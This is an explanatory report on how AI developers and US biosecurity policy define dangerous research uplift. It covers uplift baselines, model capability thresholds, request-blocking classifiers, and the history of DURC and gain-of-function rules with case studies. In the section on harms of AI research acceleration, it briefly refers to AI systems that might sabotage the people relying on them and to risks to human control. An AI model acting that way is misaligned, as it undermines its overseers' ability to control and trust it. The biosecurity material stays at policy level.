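# Defining which AI research assistance counts as dangerous capability uplift

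## What does it mean to say that AI help with research is a dangerous uplift?

In AI policy, uplift means how much more a person or group can achieve with a model than without it. Most uplift is welcome, such as when a model helps a chemist finish an analysis in a day instead of a week. Developers and governments call uplift dangerous when it could help someone cause harm on a very large scale. They worry particularly about uplift in the life sciences and in AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building better AI systems.

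AI models already do a good deal of research work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that AI agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Companies that sell such models have to decide which research help to give to anyone who asks.

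### Uplift compared with what?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a leading model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. They propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has created a new capability and needs the closest scrutiny.

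The size of the uplift then depends on what "without it" means. Suppose novices answer 40% of a set of hard biology questions correctly with a new model, 5% with no outside help, 10% with a search engine and 36% with last year's model. The uplift is a factor of 8 over no help, 4 over web search and about 1.1 over last year's model. Only the baseline differs, but the new model looks like a serious change by the first two figures and a routine release by the last.

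Real studies also show that the size of the uplift depends on the comparison. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) and some with only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But they often did worse than the models working alone, because they failed to get the best answers the models could give.

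The choice of task matters as much as the choice of baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a physical laboratory for eight weeks. In the group with AI and the internet, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. So few people finished that the true ratio between the two rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have helped, but the range excludes the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest uplift worth worrying about. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. A year later, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

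Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run studies of this kind and found that the comparison group's resources varied widely. Some studies allowed basic web search, while others provided human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before AI coding assistants, so even a trial "without AI" compares one tool with another. Another described a "boiling frog" problem, in which a large change in absolute ability can pass unnoticed if the reference point moves up a little each year.

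Several developers deal with this by tying the baseline to a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures biological assistance to novices against the tools available in 2021, and assistance with AI research against what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, keeps the 2021 date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of comparing help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These dates may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

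Comparing a model with its contemporaries can still be justified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes how a developer can skip expensive tests if a new model scores consistently below one it has already judged safe to release. And if a rival's model gives anyone the same help, a refusal inconveniences honest users and may not stop people who would misuse the help. But every developer can make this argument about every other while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic allows itself the argument under certain conditions. When the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its oversight trust must both explicitly approve the risk report.

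### Thresholds for models and rules for requests

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards or further analysis are needed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published at the time. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Testers examine the model and reach a verdict on it as a whole.

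A blocking rule determines which individual requests a model answers and which it refuses or passes to a weaker model. The rule is based on the text of a conversation, usually with little information about who is asking.

A model can be over a threshold and still answer nearly every request. Anthropic stated in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that models of this class had reached a threshold where they present significant risks. Yet in more than 95% of sessions, Fable 5's safeguards did not intervene, because most people were asking about something unrelated to those risks. A threshold can also require measures other than refusing requests. When a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, the framework requires tighter security, which makes the model harder to steal. At the "High" level for biology, it also requires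 safeguards against misuse.

A developer may also block certain requests to a model that has not crossed any threshold, because the tests are uncertain, or because the request is plainly aimed at harm and refusing it has little downside. Some blocking rules don't correspond to any threshold. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and one for automated research. Fable 5's safeguards at launch also covered two areas outside these thresholds, cyberattacks and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the company's June 2026 restriction on "frontier LLM development", its name for AI research work such as building pretraining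 pipelines, was likewise a rule about prompts.

Evidence for one kind of decision therefore does not settle the other. For example, a laboratory trial may show that a model raises novices' success rates without showing which of their questions the developer should have blocked.

### Sorting the requests

Rules for blocking harmful research are hard to write because it often looks like useful research. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes, but someone could use its results or methods to cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

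A rule can define the dual-use work it covers by list or by principle. A list-based definition names the items, such as particular pathogens or types of experiment. A principle-based definition describes the outcome to be avoided and requires judgment about which cases qualify; the US policy of July 2026 on dangerous gain-of-function research calls its version "risk-based". Lists are easier to check but miss cases that nobody anticipated when writing them. Principles can cover those cases, but with more argument about whether each one belongs.

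AI companies cannot have a biologist read every message, so they use a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and decides whether a blocking rule applies. Anthropic trains its biology classifier on examples produced from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. When the classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable Claude model instead of simply being refused. This is called fallback. Researchers who need more help can seek trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with looser safeguards.

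A classifier can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | The rule's authors meant to cover the request | The rule's authors did not mean to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocks it** | True positive: a request for help with a biological weapon goes to the weaker model | False positive: a patient's question about a blood test goes to the weaker model |
| **Classifier lets it through** | False negative: the weapon request gets the strongest model's help | True negative: the patient gets the strongest model's help |

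The table is simpler than practice, because developers sometimes draw the boundary too wide on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that many harmless questions would fall back. It calls these false positives, although the classifier was working largely as intended. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests. Frequent false alarms can therefore come from a poor classifier, a deliberately cautious rule, or both, and each cause needs a different remedy.

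Studies of whole models can also miss dangerous uplift or raise false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that helps a malicious actor cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want trials large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an uplift that matters. Broad blocking rules in biology rest on similar reasoning. That reasoning is strongest where a single miss could be disastrous, which is much less true of AI research.

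### Two kinds of harm

In biology, the feared path to harm is fairly direct. Someone wants to cause mass casualties but lacks the knowledge or skill, and a model supplies enough of what is missing. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, and a single success would be enough to cause one. Because the people involved would be individuals or teams, researchers can at least approximate the danger by giving volunteers safe substitute tasks, with and without a model.

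Help with AI research can cause harm by speeding up AI development. OpenAI's framework describes new capabilities and risks appearing faster than current oversight practices can identify and deal with them, including risks to human control of the AI system itself. Anthropic adds that fast progress in AI could disrupt the global balance of power and very quickly bring on the other threats in its policy. Another danger is that developers with weaker safeguards may obtain abilities close to those of the leading models, which is the reason Anthropic gave for blocking distillation.

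No single answer does this kind of damage. A model that explains why a training run failed helps one engineer with one problem. Any danger comes from an enormous number of such answers combined with computing power, money and staff, and much of that work happens inside the leading companies, where a rule for customers has no effect. Because the effect is aggregate, it is hard to measure by testing individuals. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, since people are only one input. The three-to-one figure that Kahn reported from OpenAI has the same limit, because it measures work done rather than how much sooner better models arrive.

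People disagree about how bad the acceleration would be. In METR's comparison of twelve company policies, eleven covered biological weapons or the wider class that includes them, while six covered automated AI research. A company can leave a risk out of its policy without denying it, but the gap suggests much less agreement about automated research. OpenAI's framework would halt further development of a model capable of fully automated AI R&D until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company's chief scientist has warned of the risks and hopes for a slowdown. But OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* says the company is trying to build an automated AI researcher, partly to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Acceleration is much less frightening if such a system improves safeguards as fast as it improves capabilities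 than if safeguards still have to wait for slow human testing and for institutions to adapt.

In either field, a definition of dangerous research help has to meet three requirements. It should cover assistance that adds materially to a serious harm, but not help for the patient with the blood test. People and classifiers should be able to apply it consistently, so that two users who ask for the same thing in different words get the same verdict. And someone must be able to revise it, because a list of pathogens goes out of date, and so does a baseline set in 2021.

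## How do lists of agents and experiments mark out dangerous biology?

From 2012 to 2026 the United States relied largely on lists to identify the biological research that most needed oversight. The lists helped define dual use research of concern (DURC), the dual-use research whose misuse could do the most damage. Scientists and universities had to apply the lists to their own projects, and their experience shows how a list-based definition works in practice.

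### The three-step test

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) required federal agencies to review the research they conducted or funded. A project counted as dual use research of concern (DURC) only if it met three conditions.

It had to involve at least one of 15 named agents or toxins. These included Ebola virus, highly pathogenic avian influenza, the smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and foot-and-mouth disease virus, which infects livestock.

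It also had to produce, aim to produce, or be "reasonably anticipated" to produce at least one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's protection without a clinical or agricultural justification
- helping the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects
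- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent from the list of 15.

If a project met both conditions, a reviewer judged whether it was "of concern", meaning that someone could directly misapply its results to pose a significant threat, with broad potential consequences, to health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

A laboratory that compares diagnostic tests for plague works with a listed agent but expects none of the seven effects, so its project isn't DURC. If another laboratory expects to make a listed virus more transmissible, a reviewer has to consider how someone could misuse the result. If a third laboratory expects the same effect in an unlisted virus, the policy doesn't apply, however dangerous the result might be.

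Research labeled DURC could go ahead, but agencies and researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk, for example by changing the experiment, adding safety measures or deciding how to publish the results. If that wasn't enough, an agency could classify the research, stop funding it or ask the researchers to redact a paper.

A second policy gave universities and other institutions a role in the review. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released it in September 2014, and it took effect a year later. Under the policy, described in OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the scientist leading a project first checked it against both lists. A committee of at least five people then decided whether the work was DURC. The institution had 30 days to report the committee's finding and, if the work was DURC, 90 days to send its funder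 a draft plan for reducing the risk. Institutions with no federal money for life-science research were exempt, but OSTP encouraged them to follow the same procedures.

### Where the seven effects came from

The list of effects is older than the list of agents. In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, often called the Fink report after its chair, Gerald Fink. It recommended special review for seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, trace the later US policies to this report.

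The Fink report also led the US government to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an advisory panel of outside experts. In 2007 the NSABB proposed a general criterion for DURC, based on whether someone could directly misapply the research to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. It added seven categories of experiment that deserved particular attention. They closely resemble the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the board did not limit them to particular pathogens.

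In 2012, the government adopted a modified version of the NSABB's criterion and limited it to research on the 15 listed agents. The last of the NSABB's categories had covered the reconstruction of any extinct or eradicated agent, but the 2012 policy covered it only if the agent was one of the 15.

### Pandemic pathogens and the 2024 merger

In 2017 OSTP issued separate guidance for research on potential pandemic pathogens. It defined these pathogens as ones likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, rather than listing specific agents. It called for extra federal review before agencies funded work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced versions. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt.

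In a draft report, the NSABB (2023) found this definition too narrow. Officials who concentrated on pathogens that were "highly" dangerous in both respects could overlook other research that raised the chance of a pandemic. The board also recommended removing the blanket exemptions, because a vaccine project could produce the same kind of pathogen as any other project. Some virologists were wary. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University argued that the largest new viral threats come from nature. He warned that unintended delays could hold back antiviral drugs and urged great caution in removing the exemptions.

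The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the DURC rules with the pandemic guidance. Category 1 kept the three-step structure of DURC but had a much longer list of agents. Category 2 covered pandemic pathogens and required an additional review by the funding department.

| Policy | Agents covered | Expected results | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
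| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents and toxins | Seven effects | Could someone directly misapply the work to pose a significant, broad threat? |
| Pandemic pathogen guidance, 2017 | No list; pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | An enhanced pathogen | Do the benefits justify the risks? |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | All Select Agents (pathogens and toxins that federal law regulates), plus most others in the two highest risk groups | Nine outcomes | Could someone misapply the work, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat? |
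| 2024 policy, Category 2 | No list; any pathogen that has pandemic potential or would gain it | Four outcomes or actions | Could the pathogen seriously threaten public health, health systems or national security? |

The risk groups in the table come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which sorts microbes into four groups by the danger they pose to people. The 2024 policy included all of Risk Group 4 and most of Risk Group 3, with exceptions for HIV, the tuberculosis bacterium and several others. It also included pathogens with no risk group if safety guidance recommended handling them at one of the two highest containment levels. Because the policy used these broad categories, officials no longer had to name every new pathogen in it.

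The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but sources disagree about whether it did. Gillum and colleagues write that President Trump rescinded it by executive order, while the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* states that it took effect the day after the order. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it and the earlier policies in July 2026.

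### Three public cases

#### Avian influenza

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had made H5N1 avian influenza transmissible between ferrets, which often stand in for people in influenza research. Their papers set off months of argument over whether journals should publish the details. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014) point out in *Biosecurity Policy in the US* that the government issued the 2012 policy while that argument continued. Three weeks later the health secretary accepted the NSABB's recommendations on revised versions of the papers.

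The DURC rule clearly covers these studies, since highly pathogenic avian influenza is on its list of agents and greater transmissibility is on its list of effects. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* concludes that both the 2012 and 2014 definitions would have captured the work if they had been in force. But this is weak evidence that the list could anticipate new problems, because the officials who wrote it already knew about the H5N1 dispute. A list also could not settle the main disagreement, over whether the benefits of the research justified the risks. Lev and Samimian-Darash write that this assessment is probably the most complicated part of carrying out the policy.

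#### Horsepox

In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus that scientists believe is extinct in nature. The team wanted to develop a better smallpox vaccine, but critics worried that the work might help someone recreate smallpox.

Horsepox was not among the 15 agents, so the work would not have met the first condition. The last of the seven effects, recreating an extinct agent, seems to describe the experiment exactly, but it applied only to listed agents. The NSABB's 2007 category would have included the experiment. The general definition of DURC might have included it too, because the definition concerned the misuse of knowledge and the critics were worried about knowledge relevant to a listed virus. But a reviewer would not have considered whether the experiment met that definition, because horsepox itself was not listed.

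Even a longer list might not have brought the horsepox work under review, because the research took place in Canada with private money and the US policies depended on federal funding. The 2024 policy would also have left a gap, since its examples of extinct and eradicated pathogens are the smallpox viruses and the 1918 influenza virus, not horsepox. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends using both the H5N1 and horsepox cases to train reviewers. The two are useful together because the H5N1 work fits the lists well and the horsepox work falls outside them.

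#### The Boston University coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid of two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The hybrid was deadlier to mice than the Omicron variant but less deadly than the original strain. Officials at the NIH institute that had supported the team said they should have been told about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to notify the institute because it had paid for the experiment itself, and that its safety committee had approved the work.

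The DURC policies didn't apply because the virus was not on the list. It was unknown when officials drew up the list in 2012, and they had not added it in the nearly three years since the pandemic began. If it had been listed, the source of the funds would not have exempted the experiment, because the 2014 policy could cover privately funded work at a university that received federal money.

The 2017 guidance had no list of agents, so the virus could not be excluded for being unlisted. The dispute was about whether the researchers should have expected to create an enhanced pathogen, and whether guidance on federal funding decisions covered an experiment that the university had paid for. The first question is difficult for the same reason that measuring a model's uplift is, because the answer depends on the baseline. The hybrid was less dangerous to mice than the original strain but more dangerous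 than Omicron, and the guidance did not make clear which comparison to use.

Under the 2024 policy the virus would probably have met the agent condition, because the policy included most pathogens that laboratories handle at the second-highest level of containment. The researchers and their institution would still have had to decide which outcomes they could reasonably anticipate.

### Why officials kept the list

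A list is easy to check. A laboratory knows which pathogens it has, and a university administrator can compare its inventory with 15 names without understanding the experiments. Scientists can tell in advance whether they need to allow time for a review. A list also limits officials, who can't extend it to research they dislike without openly changing the rule.

OSTP considered a wider scope before it issued the 2014 policy. Of the 18 comments on whether to widen the scope, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured a wider one. Eight predicted that a wider scope would harm research. One commenter suggested dropping the agents altogether and reviewing any work that could produce one of the seven effects. OSTP kept the list because many institutions had never reviewed research for this purpose, and a "well-defined subset" would be easier to start with. It promised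 to reconsider after the institutions gained experience.

The difficulties with the 2024 policy suggest that this caution was reasonable. Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop on it with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported its goals but complained about undefined terms and a lack of practical guidance. Some feared that institutions would apply the same rules very differently, and one said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". The workshop is evidence of confusion, but it doesn't measure how often institutions would have made mistakes, because it took place before the policy was due to take effect and the organisers chose whom to invite. The policy had a longer list than its predecessors, but this didn't make the whole policy clear, because people still had to interpret the expected outcomes and the level of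 risk.

The 2012 and 2014 policies had a similar weakness. Anyone could check whether a laboratory was using Ebola virus, but deciding whether a result was "reasonably anticipated" required a prediction. When OSTP asked whether lead scientists should make that prediction about their own work, nine comments supported the idea and four opposed it, on the grounds that the decision was subjective and the scientists might lack the expertise. The 2024 policy defined the phrase as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, excluding results that were possible but highly unlikely, though experts can still disagree about what counts as trivial.

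Survey results also suggest that people had different ideas of what DURC meant. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* asked staff whether their institutions conducted research subject to the 2014 policy. At public institutions, 89 of 209 respondents said yes, compared with 9 of 49 at for-profit companies and 25 of 92 at private non-profits. The overall share, about 35%, is surprisingly high for a policy limited to 15 agents and seven effects. Respondents may have come disproportionately from institutions that study dangerous pathogens, or some may have used the term more loosely than the policy did. These self-reported figures can't show whether committees classified projects correctly.

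### What the list missed and what it caught needlessly

The main objection to a list is that danger doesn't depend only on which pathogen is involved. The NSABB concluded in 2023 that the DURC policies had achieved their original purpose, but only for a small fraction of life-science research. It called the list-based approach "inherently less adaptive" than the alternatives and recommended reviewing work on any pathogen or toxin if researchers could reasonably expect the work to produce one of the seven effects.

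Some institutions were already reviewing all of their pathogen research, which went further than the policies required. The NSABB found that this created extra work, and that the amount depended on how much pathogen research an institution did. But one institution that already reviewed all its recombinant DNA work and all its research at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had told OSTP that a wider federal scope would add no burden. A short list therefore saves the most work where no wider review exists, and may save very little where one does.

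A list can also include too much. Under the 2014 policy, scientists had to refer all their work with a listed agent to the committee, even if they expected none of the seven effects. OSTP reduced the problem by exempting certain attenuated (weakened) strains, but this required another list, since someone had to decide which strains were weak enough. The 2024 policy's exceptions to Risk Group 3 served a similar purpose. Each exception spares some harmless work from review but makes the rule longer and gives officials more to update.

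Officials were slow to update the main list. It kept the same 15 agents from 2012 until OSTP issued the new policy in May 2024, a period in which the COVID-19 emergency began and ended. Institutions then had another year to prepare for the change. Lists can be updated faster, but adding a pathogen can cause problems too. For pathogens that federal law regulates, the Congressional Research Service (2023) reported that a new listing could burden diagnostic and treatment facilities with extra reporting and inspections. Exemptions for public health emergencies lasted 60 days at most, so adding a pathogen early in an outbreak could slow down the people responding to it.

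*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* describes critics' complaints that the DURC policies overlooked worrying research, discouraged valuable research and took too much time. These complaints can all be true, because a list of names can miss a dangerous experiment on one virus and delay a safe experiment on another.

### Where lists survive

The US government still uses lists to regulate the possession and movement of dangerous materials. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, lists biological agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. All 15 of the original DURC agents came from its list. Laboratories that hold these agents must register, and people with access to them must pass federal background checks. The program also requires federal review of restricted experiments.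 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no other federal scheme for laboratory biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable legal penalties like the program's.

A list works well here because people who may face legal penalties need to know exactly what the law covers. It is also much easier for an inspector to check whether a laboratory has a named agent than to predict what an experiment might produce. Export controls also rely on lists, which companies and universities use to see which pathogens, equipment and technology may need an export licence. The July 2026 policy left both systems in place.

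Researchers have also proposed using lists to control the data that AI models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for newly created data about pathogens. The proposal mainly concerns AI models built for biology. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, co-author Jassi Pannu says it isn't aimed at ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

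| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the higher levels; the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viral families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with verified identities |
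| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viral families likely to infect people | Approved uses in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in viral families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening, plus a secure computing environment |

In this kind of secure environment, researchers run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and someone checks the results before the results leave the environment. *The Cognitive Revolution's Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with Pannu, estimates that the framework would restrict only about 1% of biological data.

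The proposal fills a gap in the DURC policies, which covered experiments with physical agents. In 2023 the NSABB had advised against adding computer modelling to those policies for the time being. Bloomfield and colleagues cite early evidence that data controls could work. Two biological AI models whose developers left out certain viral data did worse on tests related to those viruses. But they acknowledge that their levels depend on an assumption about which data matter most. They rank data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour as especially risky, and the levels will need revision if models can learn the same things from large amounts of plain genetic sequence.

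Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave "little room for local, subjective decisions". They criticise the DURC policies for asking scientists what they could reasonably anticipate, and they describe complaints that NIH committees controlling access to genetic data made arbitrary decisions or blocked disfavoured research. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board turn these definitions into objective rules that name the viral families, types of data and quantities at each level. Until those rules exist, the framework looks like a list but still depends on the kind of prediction they want to avoid.

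The Board would also have to act quickly in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, when researchers around the world needed the same data at once. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. How well this protects the response depends on how soon officials recognise the outbreak and release the data.

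## What changes when dangerous research is defined by its possible consequences?

Under the earlier US policies, research that a committee labelled dual use research of concern (DURC) could usually go ahead with a plan to reduce the risk. The policy that replaced them in July 2026 bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Scientists could therefore lose a project if it fits the definition, which now depends mainly on what the work might lead to.

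The U.S. government wrote the policy to carry out Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order suspended federal funding for suspected DGOF research until new rules were in place. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, the 12-page policy largely keeps the order's wording.

### Taking the definition apart

Research counts as DGOF if it involves a biological agent, "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

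The condition about agents excludes very little. It covers toxins and any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing. It also covers microbes that spoil food, damage equipment or harm natural resources, so it includes bread mould. The old policies excluded most projects from review at the start based on the agent involved, but the new one relies on the other two conditions for nearly all the sorting.

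The new wording still lists outcomes, which closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, but there are some important changes. It drops the 2012 exception for work that disrupts immunity for a valid clinical or agricultural reason, and it now covers recreating any extinct agent.

A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that normal life uses. It lists them under "enhancing the harmful consequences" of an agent, although creating a new kind of organism does not obviously enhance an existing one. Officials evidently named mirror organisms because they doubted that the general wording would cover them. A list of outcomes stays current longer than a list of pathogens, but it still has to be updated.

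In the definition, "seeks" refers to the scientist's aim, which a reviewer can usually find in the proposal. "Has a substantial risk of achieving" requires the reviewer to forecast the result. "Achieves" refers to the actual result, which may be unexpected, so an approved project can become dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research halfway through. If that may have happened, the lead scientist must stop work immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

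The policy explains "significant negative societal consequences" as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. "Substantially" is not much more precise than "significant", but the policy's examples help, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or lost trade in an important farm commodity. The effects can also include an "information hazard", so a reviewer may consider what other people could do with the published results.

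In 2018, a student team in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition, worked on making a fungus better at killing cockroaches. The fungus is a biological agent because it harms a living organism, and making it deadlier seems to be a listed outcome. Only the last condition, on societal consequences, could keep such a project out of the category. The experts who assessed the project for *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* all thought it could continue. But iGEM considered it a near miss, because someone might reuse the methods on other pathogens, and tightened its rules the following year.

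### How likely is likely enough?

If the consequences could be serious enough, the chance of a listed outcome determines how the government treats a proposal.

| Chance of a listed outcome | Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is the aim, or there is a "substantial risk" of it | DGOF research | Prohibited |
| The work "could potentially result in" it | Potential DGOF research | Possible after independent review |
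| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Neither | Ordinary funding process |

The policy takes its lower threshold, "non-trivial likelihood", from its 2024 predecessor. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase determines whether research is banned or reviewed.

Suppose two reviewers both estimate a 10% chance that an experiment will make a bacterium resistant to a useful drug. One calls the risk substantial because resistance could lead to many deaths. The other calls it merely potential because the experiment probably won't produce resistance. They agree about the biology, so further evidence about the bacterium would not settle their disagreement.

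Soon after the release, ASM (formerly the American Society for Microbiology) objected that the policy's distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF research is "ambiguous as written" (ASM, 2026). Another passage makes the distinction harder to interpret. Potential DGOF research can receive funding once reviewers have examined a risk mitigation plan, but the policy also states that such a plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF research. These statements are consistent if the plan must change the experiment until the dangerous outcome is no longer a realistic prospect. Reviewers would then be approving a different experiment from the one the scientist first proposed.

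It is also unclear how benefits affect a project's classification. A footnote to the definition says that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against its possible harms, but not whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the banned category. According to Huxiu, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told *Science* that the wording on weighing risks and benefits was too broad and could confuse researchers.

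Guidance could settle some of these questions. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to explain to institutions how to apply it, and gave departments 180 days to issue their own guidance.

### Who makes the judgment

The process for a new proposal has five steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the work meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
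2. If it may do so, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts carry out an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
4. A single independent body, which serves every federal agency, reviews the material and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
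5. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

An expedited review, meant to take no more than 30 days, is available for declared health or agricultural emergencies and for work critical to national security.

The single review body is the clearest improvement on the earlier arrangements. Previously, the department paying for risky pathogen research also reviewed it, a practice that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote would end. The agencies still set up the body and make the final decisions, but the same people will at least judge cases from different universities. The body's members are to include specialists in ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement as well as biology. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, which could gradually show researchers where the boundaries lie.

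Most proposals will never reach the review body. If a scientist attests that a project is not potential DGOF research and the agency agrees, the review ends there. The body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these attestations each year, but it doesn't have to audit any.

The process therefore relies heavily on scientists to judge their own work. Gillum and colleagues cite research finding that lead scientists with high standing in their institutions often resisted safety requirements. But scientists know their own experiments best, and no central body could examine every life sciences proposal from scratch.

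The penalties give scientists a strong reason to be careful. A violation can end their current federal funding and make them ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may also treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. Scientists can face these penalties for deliberately false attestations, and also for failing to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody had anticipated.

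A scientist who reports a borderline project may lose several months, while one who wrongly leaves it out may lose five years of funding. Many will presumably report too much or choose a safer topic. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that scientists run experiments because they can't always predict what the experiments will produce. The review body can measure over-reporting by its workload, but the experiments that scientists quietly abandon will be much harder to count.

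Institutions may struggle as well. One passage requires a review committee only where research has the potential to be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life-science funding. The broader reading would cover many institutions with few specialist staff. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a survey in which 68 respondents said their institution had only one biosafety or biosecurity practitioner, and 19 said it had none.

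### The three cases under the new definition

The H5N1 influenza studies would be dangerous gain-of-function research, because the teams deliberately made a dangerous virus more transmissible. Careful reviewers could still disagree about how much the possible benefits for vaccines should count.

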